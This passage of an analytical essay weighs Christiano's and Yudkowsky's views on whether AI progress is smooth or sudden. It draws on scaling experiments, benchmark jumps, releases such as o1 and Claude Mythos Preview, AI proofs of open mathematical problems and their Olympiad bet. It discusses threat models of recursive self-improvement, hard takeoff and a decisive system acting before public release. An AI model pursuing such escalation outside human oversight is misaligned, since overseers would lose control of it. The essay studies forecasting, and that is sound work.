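Wei replied, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, neither is any use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument about general abilities, which is that people find out what a model can do by using it, and its usefulness depends on how it does on the all-or-nothing measure.

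How much this matters depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. If a computer can easily check the work, a model can be useful well before it is reliable, because it can try again. A model that completes a 20-step task 12% of the time would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 73% of the time, and one with a 36% success rate would do so about 99% of the time. If nobody can check the work, a model may be of little use until it almost never fails, as with Yudkowsky's driverless car.

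GPT-5 repeatedly failed the same METR tasks, which shows that real attempts aren't independent, so trying again helps less than the calculation implies. The calculation still suggests that AI should become valuable more gradually in programming, where tests catch many mistakes, than in work where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to notice.

A smooth measure could also warn people that a sudden gain is coming, if they know which measure to watch. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could use one to predict exact-match scores. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its computing power, but Wei wrote that other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half as much. The DeepMind paper suggests that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about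 measuring progress in Go by handicap stones.

I think this objection is fair about forecasting, but it is weaker against accuracy per step, because any researcher could have chosen that measure beforehand. Someone who saw accuracy per step rise from 80% to 90% would have good reason to expect many more complete successes soon.

### Sudden gains that better scoring doesn't remove

Wei also pointed to a task where changing the measure didn't remove the jump. When models wrote out words from a phonetic alphabet, their loss itself fell sharply at a certain size. Later researchers looked for more cases like this, with the advantage of training their own models.

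Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with equal loss did about equally well on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved smoothly as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

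Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they scored the exam questions by the probability each model gave to the correct answer, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it. But scores rose gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so this was a change of slope rather than a jump. It would still have misled a forecaster, because the flat part of the curve gave no sign that progress was about to start.

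Another explanation is luck. Training is expensive, so developers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which affects things like their starting parameters. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers.

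At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The share in the better group grew gradually with size. If that share rises from 40% to 60% between one size and the next, the typical model goes from failure to success, although the chance of success has risen by only 20 percentage points. Someone who trained one model of each size would see a sharp jump, and the size at which it appeared would depend partly on luck.

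Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced exact scores with a measure based on loss. This counts against the idea that better measures will smooth out every jump, and against the idea that each ability has a single critical size. Successful models first appeared abruptly, when the networks reached three layers, but most models didn't succeed until they were considerably larger.

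They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reset the final layers of its half-billion-parameter version 80 times and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. At 10% the copies divided into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around chance or better. However, much of the difference between the groups came from whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a real difference in behaviour but far short of general intelligence.

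Skills can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten of each size. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability a model gave to the right number stayed very low for most of its early training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in different models, and on average earlier in larger ones. Some of the smallest models never learned the task.

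Baherwani and colleagues traced these gains to attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier words it draws on. They copied attention patterns from just after the sudden gain into the model saved just before it, changing nothing else, and this recovered most of the improvement. This is strong evidence that, at least on these simple tasks, the models had been held back because they hadn't yet learned which earlier words to draw on.

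### Warning signs inside the models

The most extreme sudden gains come from "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found quantities inside such networks that improve smoothly before the sudden change. But grokking may not matter much for practical systems. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe its standard form in realistic settings have failed.

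Internal measures seem to change before other skills appear too. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked how many independent dimensions a model uses to represent its input. Across six model sizes and three random seeds, this measure changed before the model learned a hard task in all 54 cases. But because the same measure changes before every hard task, it can't be used to predict which skill is coming.

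Researchers can predict the timing of at least one abrupt change, the formation of induction heads, which are parts of a model that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when they form, based on the number and length of passages used in each training step. The formula worked well for all three random seeds tried. Baherwani and colleagues found much more variation between seeds, perhaps because they tested narrower skills, often with a single prompt.

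As of late 2026, scoring methods explain many of the jumps in published charts, but some skills appear abruptly in small models even on continuous measures, so the evidence fits neither original position. Researchers have partly moved on to asking how this happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats the study of how abilities develop during training as one of the field's six main programmes.

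*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes two ways a score can jump. A smoothly improving model can pass a cut-off, or a large model can work in a qualitatively different way from a small one. Yudkowsky's core of generality would be an extreme case of the second. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found are also new mechanisms, but each helps with particular kinds of text, and none gives a model abilities in many unrelated fields at once.

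### A hundred sudden skills and one smooth average

A test's average score can rise steadily even if none of the skills it measures improves gradually. For example, a test might cover a hundred skills, each of which goes from 0% to 100% at its own level of computing power. If those levels are evenly spaced, each step up in computing power adds one skill and raises the average score by one point.

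The average can rise smoothly even if the skills aren't evenly spaced. If the hundred skills appeared at random across a hundred increases in computing power, the largest single rise would usually be only four or five points. But if 40 of the skills depended on the same discovery, they would arrive together and the average would jump by 40 points. A smooth average is therefore evidence that the skills in it haven't shared one big threshold so far, but not that each skill developed smoothly.

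Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of why loss falls so predictably as models grow. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, or "quanta", each of which it has either learned or not. A unit might be a fact or a small procedure. Some are useful much more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The share of cases that need unit number *k* is

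pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to one. If α is 1, for example, the first unit is needed in about 61% of cases, the second in 15%, the tenth in 0.6% and the hundredth in 0.006%.

Suppose the loss on a case is *b* before the model has learned the unit it needs and *a* afterwards. A model that has learned the first *n* units still has loss *b* on every case that needs a later one. Adding up those cases gives an average loss of about

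Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)).

This is a power law, the kind of smooth curve that researchers see. Each unit arrives suddenly, but later units matter in so few cases that their individual steps are too small to see. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 in a family of real language models. At that rate, halving the loss would take a model roughly 4,200 times as large.

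They tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to classify the sum of the digits in three particular positions of a string of 100 zeros and ones as even or odd. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. Networks learned each one suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss followed a smooth power law.

In real language, Michaud and colleagues found some words that models suddenly learned to predict at a certain size, but predictions for most words improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on many units, but that assumption makes the theory harder to test, since almost any curve could be a sum of enough small steps.

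Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found more direct evidence by separating a smooth loss curve into its parts. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped examples by how their losses changed. Grouping by ordinary loss curves separated the examples only by digit position. When they also split the loss changes by which combination of parameters had moved, they found a group of examples that depended on carrying a digit. The model had learned carrying in a burst that neither the average loss curve nor the curves for individual examples revealed.

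The quantization model has weaknesses as a full theory of learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that it predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), the units that researchers find often don't correspond to recognizable skills, and the theory treats them as independent. But skills build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

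Large surprises are more plausible when skills depend on one another. A complex ability that needs ten simpler ones would appear only when the last of them did, even if the other nine had existed for years. People could predict it if they knew all ten components and tested each one. This is easy for arithmetic, but nobody has a list of the components of original scientific research.

The theory also suggests that a model's loss is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A unit's effect on loss depends on how often it helps to predict the training text, which may have little to do with how much it matters in the world. Predicting text very rarely requires the ability to design a better AI, so a model could acquire that ability with hardly any change in its loss. Christiano could reply that developers will measure this ability directly because it is valuable, as TasteVal already tries to do.

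### Small experiments and the threshold for self-improvement

These experiments show that some abilities can improve suddenly even while loss falls smoothly, so gradualists can't rely on smooth loss curves alone. They also show that a model can be changing before its score jumps, which means pessimists can't treat every abrupt rise as a sign of deep unpredictability.

These experiments do much less to separate Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's. Christiano's firm predictions were about measures that many people work to improve and that matter to large markets, and few people are paid to unscramble words or add 40-digit numbers. If Christiano's view implied an 80% chance that some narrow skills would appear suddenly even on good measures, and Yudkowsky's implied a 90% chance, the studies would favour Yudkowsky's view by a ratio of only about 1.1. Neither man gave these figures, but their actual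 estimates are unlikely to be very far apart.

The experiments also provide almost no evidence about a threshold in self-improvement. In all of them, people chose the training method without any influence from the model, so the experiments lacked the feedback that Yudkowsky's threshold depends on. An AI's research skill could rise smoothly through such a threshold and still cause explosive growth, or it could appear suddenly without causing such growth, because each further improvement was harder to find than the last.

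A more relevant experiment would have AIs of different ability improve their successors over several generations, with the same computing power each time and no human help. If weaker AIs produced small but lasting gains and stronger ones produced steadily larger gains, that would support Christiano's expectation that slow self-improvement comes well before fast. If every AI below some level stalled after a generation or two, while gains kept accelerating for one only slightly above it, that would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than any sudden gain in arithmetic.

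## Model releases that beat the trend

Few companies would pay for the skills that appeared suddenly in those experiments. The main commercial models are a harder test of Christiano's view, because their developers spend heavily and compete to improve the same abilities. Several of these models seemed well ahead of the trend: GPT-4, the first models OpenAI trained to reason, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the models that solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026.

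On Epoch's general index, the largest of these leads over the earlier trend was about 16 months. On some narrower tests, the leads were decades long, but mostly because earlier models had scored close to zero.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI puts it at 126 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 113 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of its predecessor. The current index starts in 2023, so it has no trend from before GPT-4. The best substitute is the later trend among models without reasoning training, which rose by a little over 6 points a year. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022. Starting from 113 points on that date, AI would have reached 126 around April 2024 at the later rate, so GPT-4 was about 13 months early.

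That figure is rough. The 90% interval runs from 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and from 105 to 118 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 4 points lower than the March version. The true lead could plausibly be anything from a few months to two years.

Progress at the frontier then almost stopped. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the typical leader since then has held the top spot for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Claude 3 Opus, which overtook it in February 2024, scored only a third of a point higher. By then the trend line from GPT-3.5 had reached about 125.5, so the top score was almost back on trend.

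GPT-4 is weak evidence for choosing between the two views. We might expect a large step followed by a flat year when one company makes an unusually big investment and its rivals need a year to match it. OpenAI had also predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, so its staff had reason to expect some of the improvement.

### The first reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained with reinforcement learning. The full o1 followed in December. The table compares these releases and GPT-4 with the trend for models without reasoning training.

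| Release | Best earlier score without reasoning training | New score | When the old trend would have reached it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 113 | 126 | About April 2024 | 13 months |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 130 | 137 | About May 2025 | 8 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 135 | 143 | About April 2026 | 16 months |

The leads in the last two rows depend on a trend line that includes models released after o1-mini. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have seen slower progress, because the best score had risen by only 4 points in the 15 months since GPT-4. Extrapolating that rate would make o1-mini about two years early and o1 nearly four. But that trend starts at GPT-4, which was itself ahead of schedule, so these figures are probably too high.

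Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described progress best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the two lines on the current index were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year, so within about seven months the faster rate had added more to the reasoning models' lead than the initial jump did.

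The date of the change is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated it to April 2024, five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use a reasoning model. The same analysis dated a smaller speed-up in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Reasoning training is still the most likely cause of most of the acceleration, but other improvements may have started it.

The most dramatic scores came from OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?*, o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be hard for AI. It also scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult math problems on which earlier leading models had scored at most 2%.

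The ARC-AGI result is an enormous jump by the formula AI Impacts uses. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had scored GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. At that rate of 1.25 points a year, AI would have needed another 66 years to reach o3's score. But percentage scores often stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly, so extrapolating them in a straight line is unreliable. OpenAI's o1-preview had also solved about a fifth of the puzzles in September, so the rise took at least two steps. And hardly anyone had been trying to make money from solving these puzzles, so Christiano's prediction of smooth progress doesn't clearly apply to them.

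FrontierMath was too new to have a trend. On a logistic scale, going from 2% to 25% is about the same gain as going from 50% to 94%, a large increase for one generation of models. It is also closer to the kind of evidence Shulman proposed in 2021.

### Did reasoning training meet Shulman's test?

In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky asked Shulman what early sign would convince him that he was living in "the Eliezerverse", the world as Yudkowsky described it. Shulman answered "huge kinks in loss graphs on automated programming/Putnam problems" (Shulman and Yudkowsky). The Putnam is a difficult mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. Shulman added that the kinks would have to come from a local discovery rather than from scaling up inputs, and that its impact would have to be much bigger than that of advances like the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern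 language models.

Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks would favour his view, though he doubted they required anything much bigger than the Transformer. He was surprised that Christiano would accept this as a test. Yudkowsky had declined to predict any kinks for a three-year period, and OpenAI released o1-preview nine days before it ended.

There is a good case that reasoning training met the test. Its biggest gains were in programming and mathematics. On a benchmark of real programming tasks, o1 failed 51% of the time, and o3, which OpenAI announced about three months later, failed 28% of the time. The gains also came mostly from a new way of training models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the computing power used to train a model.

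They then estimated how much more computing power an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model's scores. They fitted a curve relating computing power to scores for the company's earlier models, used it to find how much computing power would have produced the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the amount used to train the ordinary model. On a test of difficult science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to training with about nine times as much computing power. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about ten times, but estimates ranged from no gain to a hundred times.

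The commenter on Sempere's post assumed that developers were increasing their computing power about tenfold each year. At that rate, the tenfold gain from reasoning training was worth about one year of extra investment, or two years at the top of the range. This is similar to o1's 16-month lead on the Epoch index and far short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted.

It is also unclear whether reasoning training mattered more than the Transformer. Epoch AI thought this plausible on the benchmarks it used, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains it measured to switching to Transformers. Most of the other innovations it tested had small effects, and together they improved efficiency less than tenfold. By this measure, reasoning training was worth as much as many ordinary improvements combined, but less than the Transformer.

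Epoch AI estimated that about half of the improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from letting the model think for longer. With extended thinking, it wrote 10 to 20 times as much text per answer, so users paid for more computing power with each question. In Shulman's terms, that half looks more like a larger input than a discovery.

Other companies soon built reasoning models too. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that scored higher on the Epoch index than o1-preview, which had come out four months earlier. Anthropic and Google had their own by the end of February. GPT-4, by contrast, had kept its lead for about a year. The new method spread much faster than Yudkowsky's scenario of a single project pulling ahead would suggest.

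The gains were also uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models did little better than others at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. If the gains had come from discovering a core of generality, these results should have improved too.

Cotra made a more general objection in 2021, that the long-run trends people extrapolate already include innovations like the Transformer, so forecasters who extend those trends are implicitly expecting more such innovations. If so, one advance on that scale every several years is normal. But reasoning training changed the slope of the trend, so a forecast that extended the old line would have fallen further behind every month.

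Reasoning training met about half of the test. It produced a clear kink in the fields Shulman named, largely because of a new method, but the kink wasn't huge and the method wasn't clearly bigger than the Transformer. Suppose Christiano's view implied a 55% chance of no kink by 2026, a 40% chance of one about this size and a 5% chance of a huge one, while Yudkowsky's implied 25%, 55% and 20%. On these figures, which neither man gave, what happened would favour Yudkowsky by about 1.4 to one, whereas a huge kink would have favoured him by four to one.

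### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, called it a leap forward in cybersecurity skills, and limited access to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, AI would have reached its score around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead.

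Individual tests make the gain look larger. On one test of complete simulated attacks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 0% and Mythos Preview scored 29%. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released seven weeks after Mythos Preview, scored 17%. In one of the simulated networks run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the exercise in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. All-or-nothing scoring explains part of these differences, as it did for the 20-step tasks in the last section. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

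The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding unknown flaws is much weaker. Together, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones if companies had spent as much on them. A Mythos Preview search of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, produced one minor flaw and four false alarms, according to its maintainers. They had already been using other AI tools, and their lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than those tools did. The clearest improvement was that it raised fewer false alarms than earlier models.

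The benchmarks, which measure what a model can do with a known flaw, showed a real but moderate jump. The count of newly discovered flaws measures ability multiplied by spending, and it would have risen sharply even if ability had stayed the same.

Some of the gain in exploitation also came from a larger model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that Mythos didn't break the trend, given its size and the time since earlier models. But he thought the renewed ability to make models bigger was effectively a trend break in itself, and that AI had crossed a threshold where its cybersecurity skills were frightening. The gain in exploitation was less than a year's progress, as Christiano would expect, but the skill's practical importance may have changed abruptly, as Yudkowsky had warned in his example of the driverless car.

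Mythos-class models don't stand out on the general index. Claude Fable 5, a model in this class that Anthropic released publicly in June 2026, scored 162.5, within a point of the reasoning trend. Epoch used that score to fit the trend line, so the close match is partly automatic, but a very large jump would still have been visible.

### How release dates create steps

Developers improve their models continually, but the public sees only the versions they release. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point every month. The public sees steps of two points if the company releases a model every two months and steps of 12 points if it releases one a year, even though progress inside the company is the same.

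A change in how often companies release models can also look like a change in the rate of progress. The best public model is on average about six points behind the best internal one when releases are yearly, but only about one point behind when they come every two months. A company that switches from yearly releases to one every two months will therefore seem to gain an extra five points, though its research is no faster. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing a straight line between successive record scores, and the speed-up after 2024 remained.

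How far a model beats the trend also depends on the date assigned to it. OpenAI announced o3's results in December 2024 but didn't release the model until April 2025. The released version scored 147 on the Epoch index, which put it only about one month ahead of the trend for reasoning models. If the December version was equally good, it was about five months ahead when OpenAI announced it.

How large a jump Mythos Preview appears to be can depend on which version researchers test. Anthropic had an earlier internal version that scored very close to GPT-5.5 on security benchmarks. Epoch AI explains that some sceptics who saw no large gain were looking at results for this earlier version. Several of the older tests were also too easy to show a difference between the later version and GPT-5.5. If Anthropic had released both versions in turn, the same progress would have looked like two smaller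 steps.

Unreleased models make the comparison harder still. METR's November 2026 estimate of progress at Anthropic was higher than the company's published figure, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released (Globaia). If internal models are six months ahead of public ones and progress is 14 points a year, adding them to a chart of public models would raise the latest score by 7 points, which would look like a jump even if the pace of progress hadn't changed.

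Release delays can also hide jumps. A company that made a sudden discovery could release weaker versions first, and outsiders would see smooth improvement. This matters more for Yudkowsky's view than for Christiano's, because in Yudkowsky's scenario the decisive system could do its damage before anyone released it. A smooth public record is therefore weak evidence about what is happening inside the companies. For Christiano's predictions about products and income, the public release date is the right date to use.

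### Open problems in mathematics

The 2026 results in mathematics look the most like a sudden jump. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Yudkowsky noted that just a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035 (Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

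However, AI had been visibly improving on easier problems for over two years. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years earlier people were mocking leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply. High-school mathematics was still a challenge in mid-2024. Models then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by the end of 2025 they were solving problems that only the best human experts were meant to be able to solve (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*). In January 2026, Epoch AI wrote that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved.

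That soon happened, beginning with minor problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős left a long list of questions, and between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the website that tracks them, though for some this only meant that somebody had found an old solution (Quanta Magazine (2026)). By late March 2026, AI had helped to solve about 50 (Dahlgren (2026), in *AI for mathematics*), roughly as many as the website had marked solved every nine months in the earlier period.

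Mathematicians also set AI some problems of known difficulty. In First Proof, a test held in early 2026, they chose ten results from their own unpublished papers and gave AI companies a week to prove them. OpenAI's model seemed to prove five and Google DeepMind's six, and each proved several that the other couldn't (Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). In March, AI solved its first problem from Epoch's list of open research questions, which the problem's author had rated only "moderately interesting" (Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*). By the end of July, it had solved three of the 50 on the expanded list (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)). Epoch's tally is better evidence than a list of successes because it includes the problems AI failed to solve.

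In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, and in August OpenAI said that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten major problems (Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). OpenAI's Noam Brown said at the time that the company had tried other major problems without success, apparently including some of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize (The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*). In September, OpenAI solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

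On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 and proved special cases of about 100 more. On average, each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which the paper very roughly estimates to cost $100 to $1,000.

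The number of problems a model solves can jump even when its ability rises steadily. Suppose there are 4,000 equally hard problems, and a model's chance of solving each one follows a logistic curve as its ability increases. If the chance starts at about 0.25% and ability rises one unit at a time, the model will solve about 10 problems, then 27, 72, 190 and 477. Someone following the news would see few results and then hundreds, though each improvement was the same size. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would spread the results out, but the count could still rise much faster than ability.

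One of OpenAI's papers also made progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself, which concerns the zeros of a function that determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians knew that the important zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the line at ½. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver at its edge. The paper ruled them out above ⅞ and, by symmetry, below ⅛, which together make up a quarter of the strip.

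The difference shows in the error of a standard formula for estimating the number of primes below *x*. OpenAI's result limits the error to roughly *x*^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis limits it to roughly *x*^(1/2). If *x* is 10²⁴, these limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹², ignoring smaller factors. The second result was therefore much stronger, and came only six weeks later. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that no one had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the hypothesis. They add that OpenAI had not used its standard procedure for this paper, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

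This result was a jump in what had been proved about the zeros, after more than 160 years of very slow progress. It was also the latest in a series of increasingly difficult results by AI. As with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the record changed abruptly after years of improvement, in this case once AI could solve problems that the best mathematicians couldn't.

A mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had also been writing a proof without AI. His draft is more than 900 pages long, and he says it is far from ready. If it is correct, human methods were already enough to prove the hypothesis, and the AI proof is less of an outlier than it seems.

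Still, the speed supports Yudkowsky to some extent. He had predicted that AI would pass through the range of human ability faster in each new field. Go programs took more than three decades, while in mathematics AI went from struggling with high-school problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis in about two and a half years. This is modest evidence, because Christiano also expected progress to speed up. Much of the speed also has the same cause as the kink of late 2024, so reasoning training and the mathematics results are not two independent points in Yudkowsky's favour.

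Yudkowsky regards the Riemann proof as a serious warning. He wrote that people had named it in advance, more often than any other result, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI (Zvi). Before the proof, he said, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which isn't weapons-grade but could soon lead to uranium that is. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

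That argument is mainly about how close dangerous AI is, and it would apply equally if progress had been smooth. It also depends on how well the methods carry over to other work. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for such a proof may not generalize far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The models failed to design useful new evaluations for METR that November, which gives this view some support.

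## Forecasts and bets recorded in advance

After a result like the Riemann proof, people on either side can usually explain why they should have expected it. That is harder to do if they wrote down a forecast first. Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded only one clear disagreement on which both gave odds. It was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which some of the world's best school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems.

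### The Olympiad bet

The bet grew out of an argument in the comments under one of the 2021 logs. Yudkowsky suggested that he was more optimistic than Christiano about AI that proves theorems. He said he wouldn't be surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and an Olympiad gold medal in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1%, and soon afterwards put the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. Another commenter mentioned that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was about 8% by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his was at least 16%.

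Christiano then went through the contests from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very good theorem prover would do on each problem. He thought gold was unlikely in four years, tough but possible in another four, and quite conceivable in two. He had underestimated how often four solved problems are enough for a gold medal. An AI would also have four attempts between 2022 and 2025, and one of them might be an easy year. He raised his estimate for gold to 8%, but put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4%.

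In early 2022, Christiano published forecasts for AI winning IMO gold and for AI solving the hardest problem in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He included Yudkowsky's figure for gold, but Yudkowsky never gave one for the hardest problem. The hardest problem would normally be the sixth, but the third would count instead if the sixth was geometry, or if the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics. Christiano made these exceptions because he expected computers to find geometry and some kinds of algebra easier than people do.

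In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems and finished one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some of the proofs took much longer than the contest allows. The systems solved the sixth problem but not the third, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra.

A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results. Each company's model solved five problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the mark needed for gold, so Yudkowsky won the bet on gold. Neither model solved the sixth, a combinatorics problem about covering a grid with rectangular tiles. That was the hardest problem under the rule, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen.

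### How much credit Yudkowsky earned

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of two is worth one bit. Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had:

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit

Someone who had trusted the two men equally, and had no other evidence, would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. He had much more to lose than to gain because both men thought gold was unlikely and he gave it the lower probability.

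Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected the AIs to fail, but Yudkowsky earned one bit because he gave success a higher probability. If Christiano had kept his original estimate of 4%, he would have lost two bits.

The arithmetic is also valid only if the bet was a fair sample of each man's judgement. Christiano first wrote that a win should give Yudkowsky twice his own weight as a forecaster. A commenter objected that about 1.05 times would be more reasonable, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano mostly agreed, moved the sentence to a footnote, and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

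### Why the medal says more about pace

Christiano also wrote that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He thought a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit AI more than slow, smooth scaling does. But he said he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

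In the same post he explained why the bet would reveal little about whether progress is continuous. Theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate, and it had received too little investment for his prediction about crowded fields to apply. It also had little economic importance, so the result wouldn't test his prediction about heavy investment in valuable technologies.

This is hard to reconcile with raising the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The smaller update looks more reasonable given how the medal was won. OpenAI and DeepMind used versions of their general reasoning models, which came from the best-funded part of AI research. DeepMind had come within a point of gold the year before, and both companies' models then scored exactly at the gold threshold.

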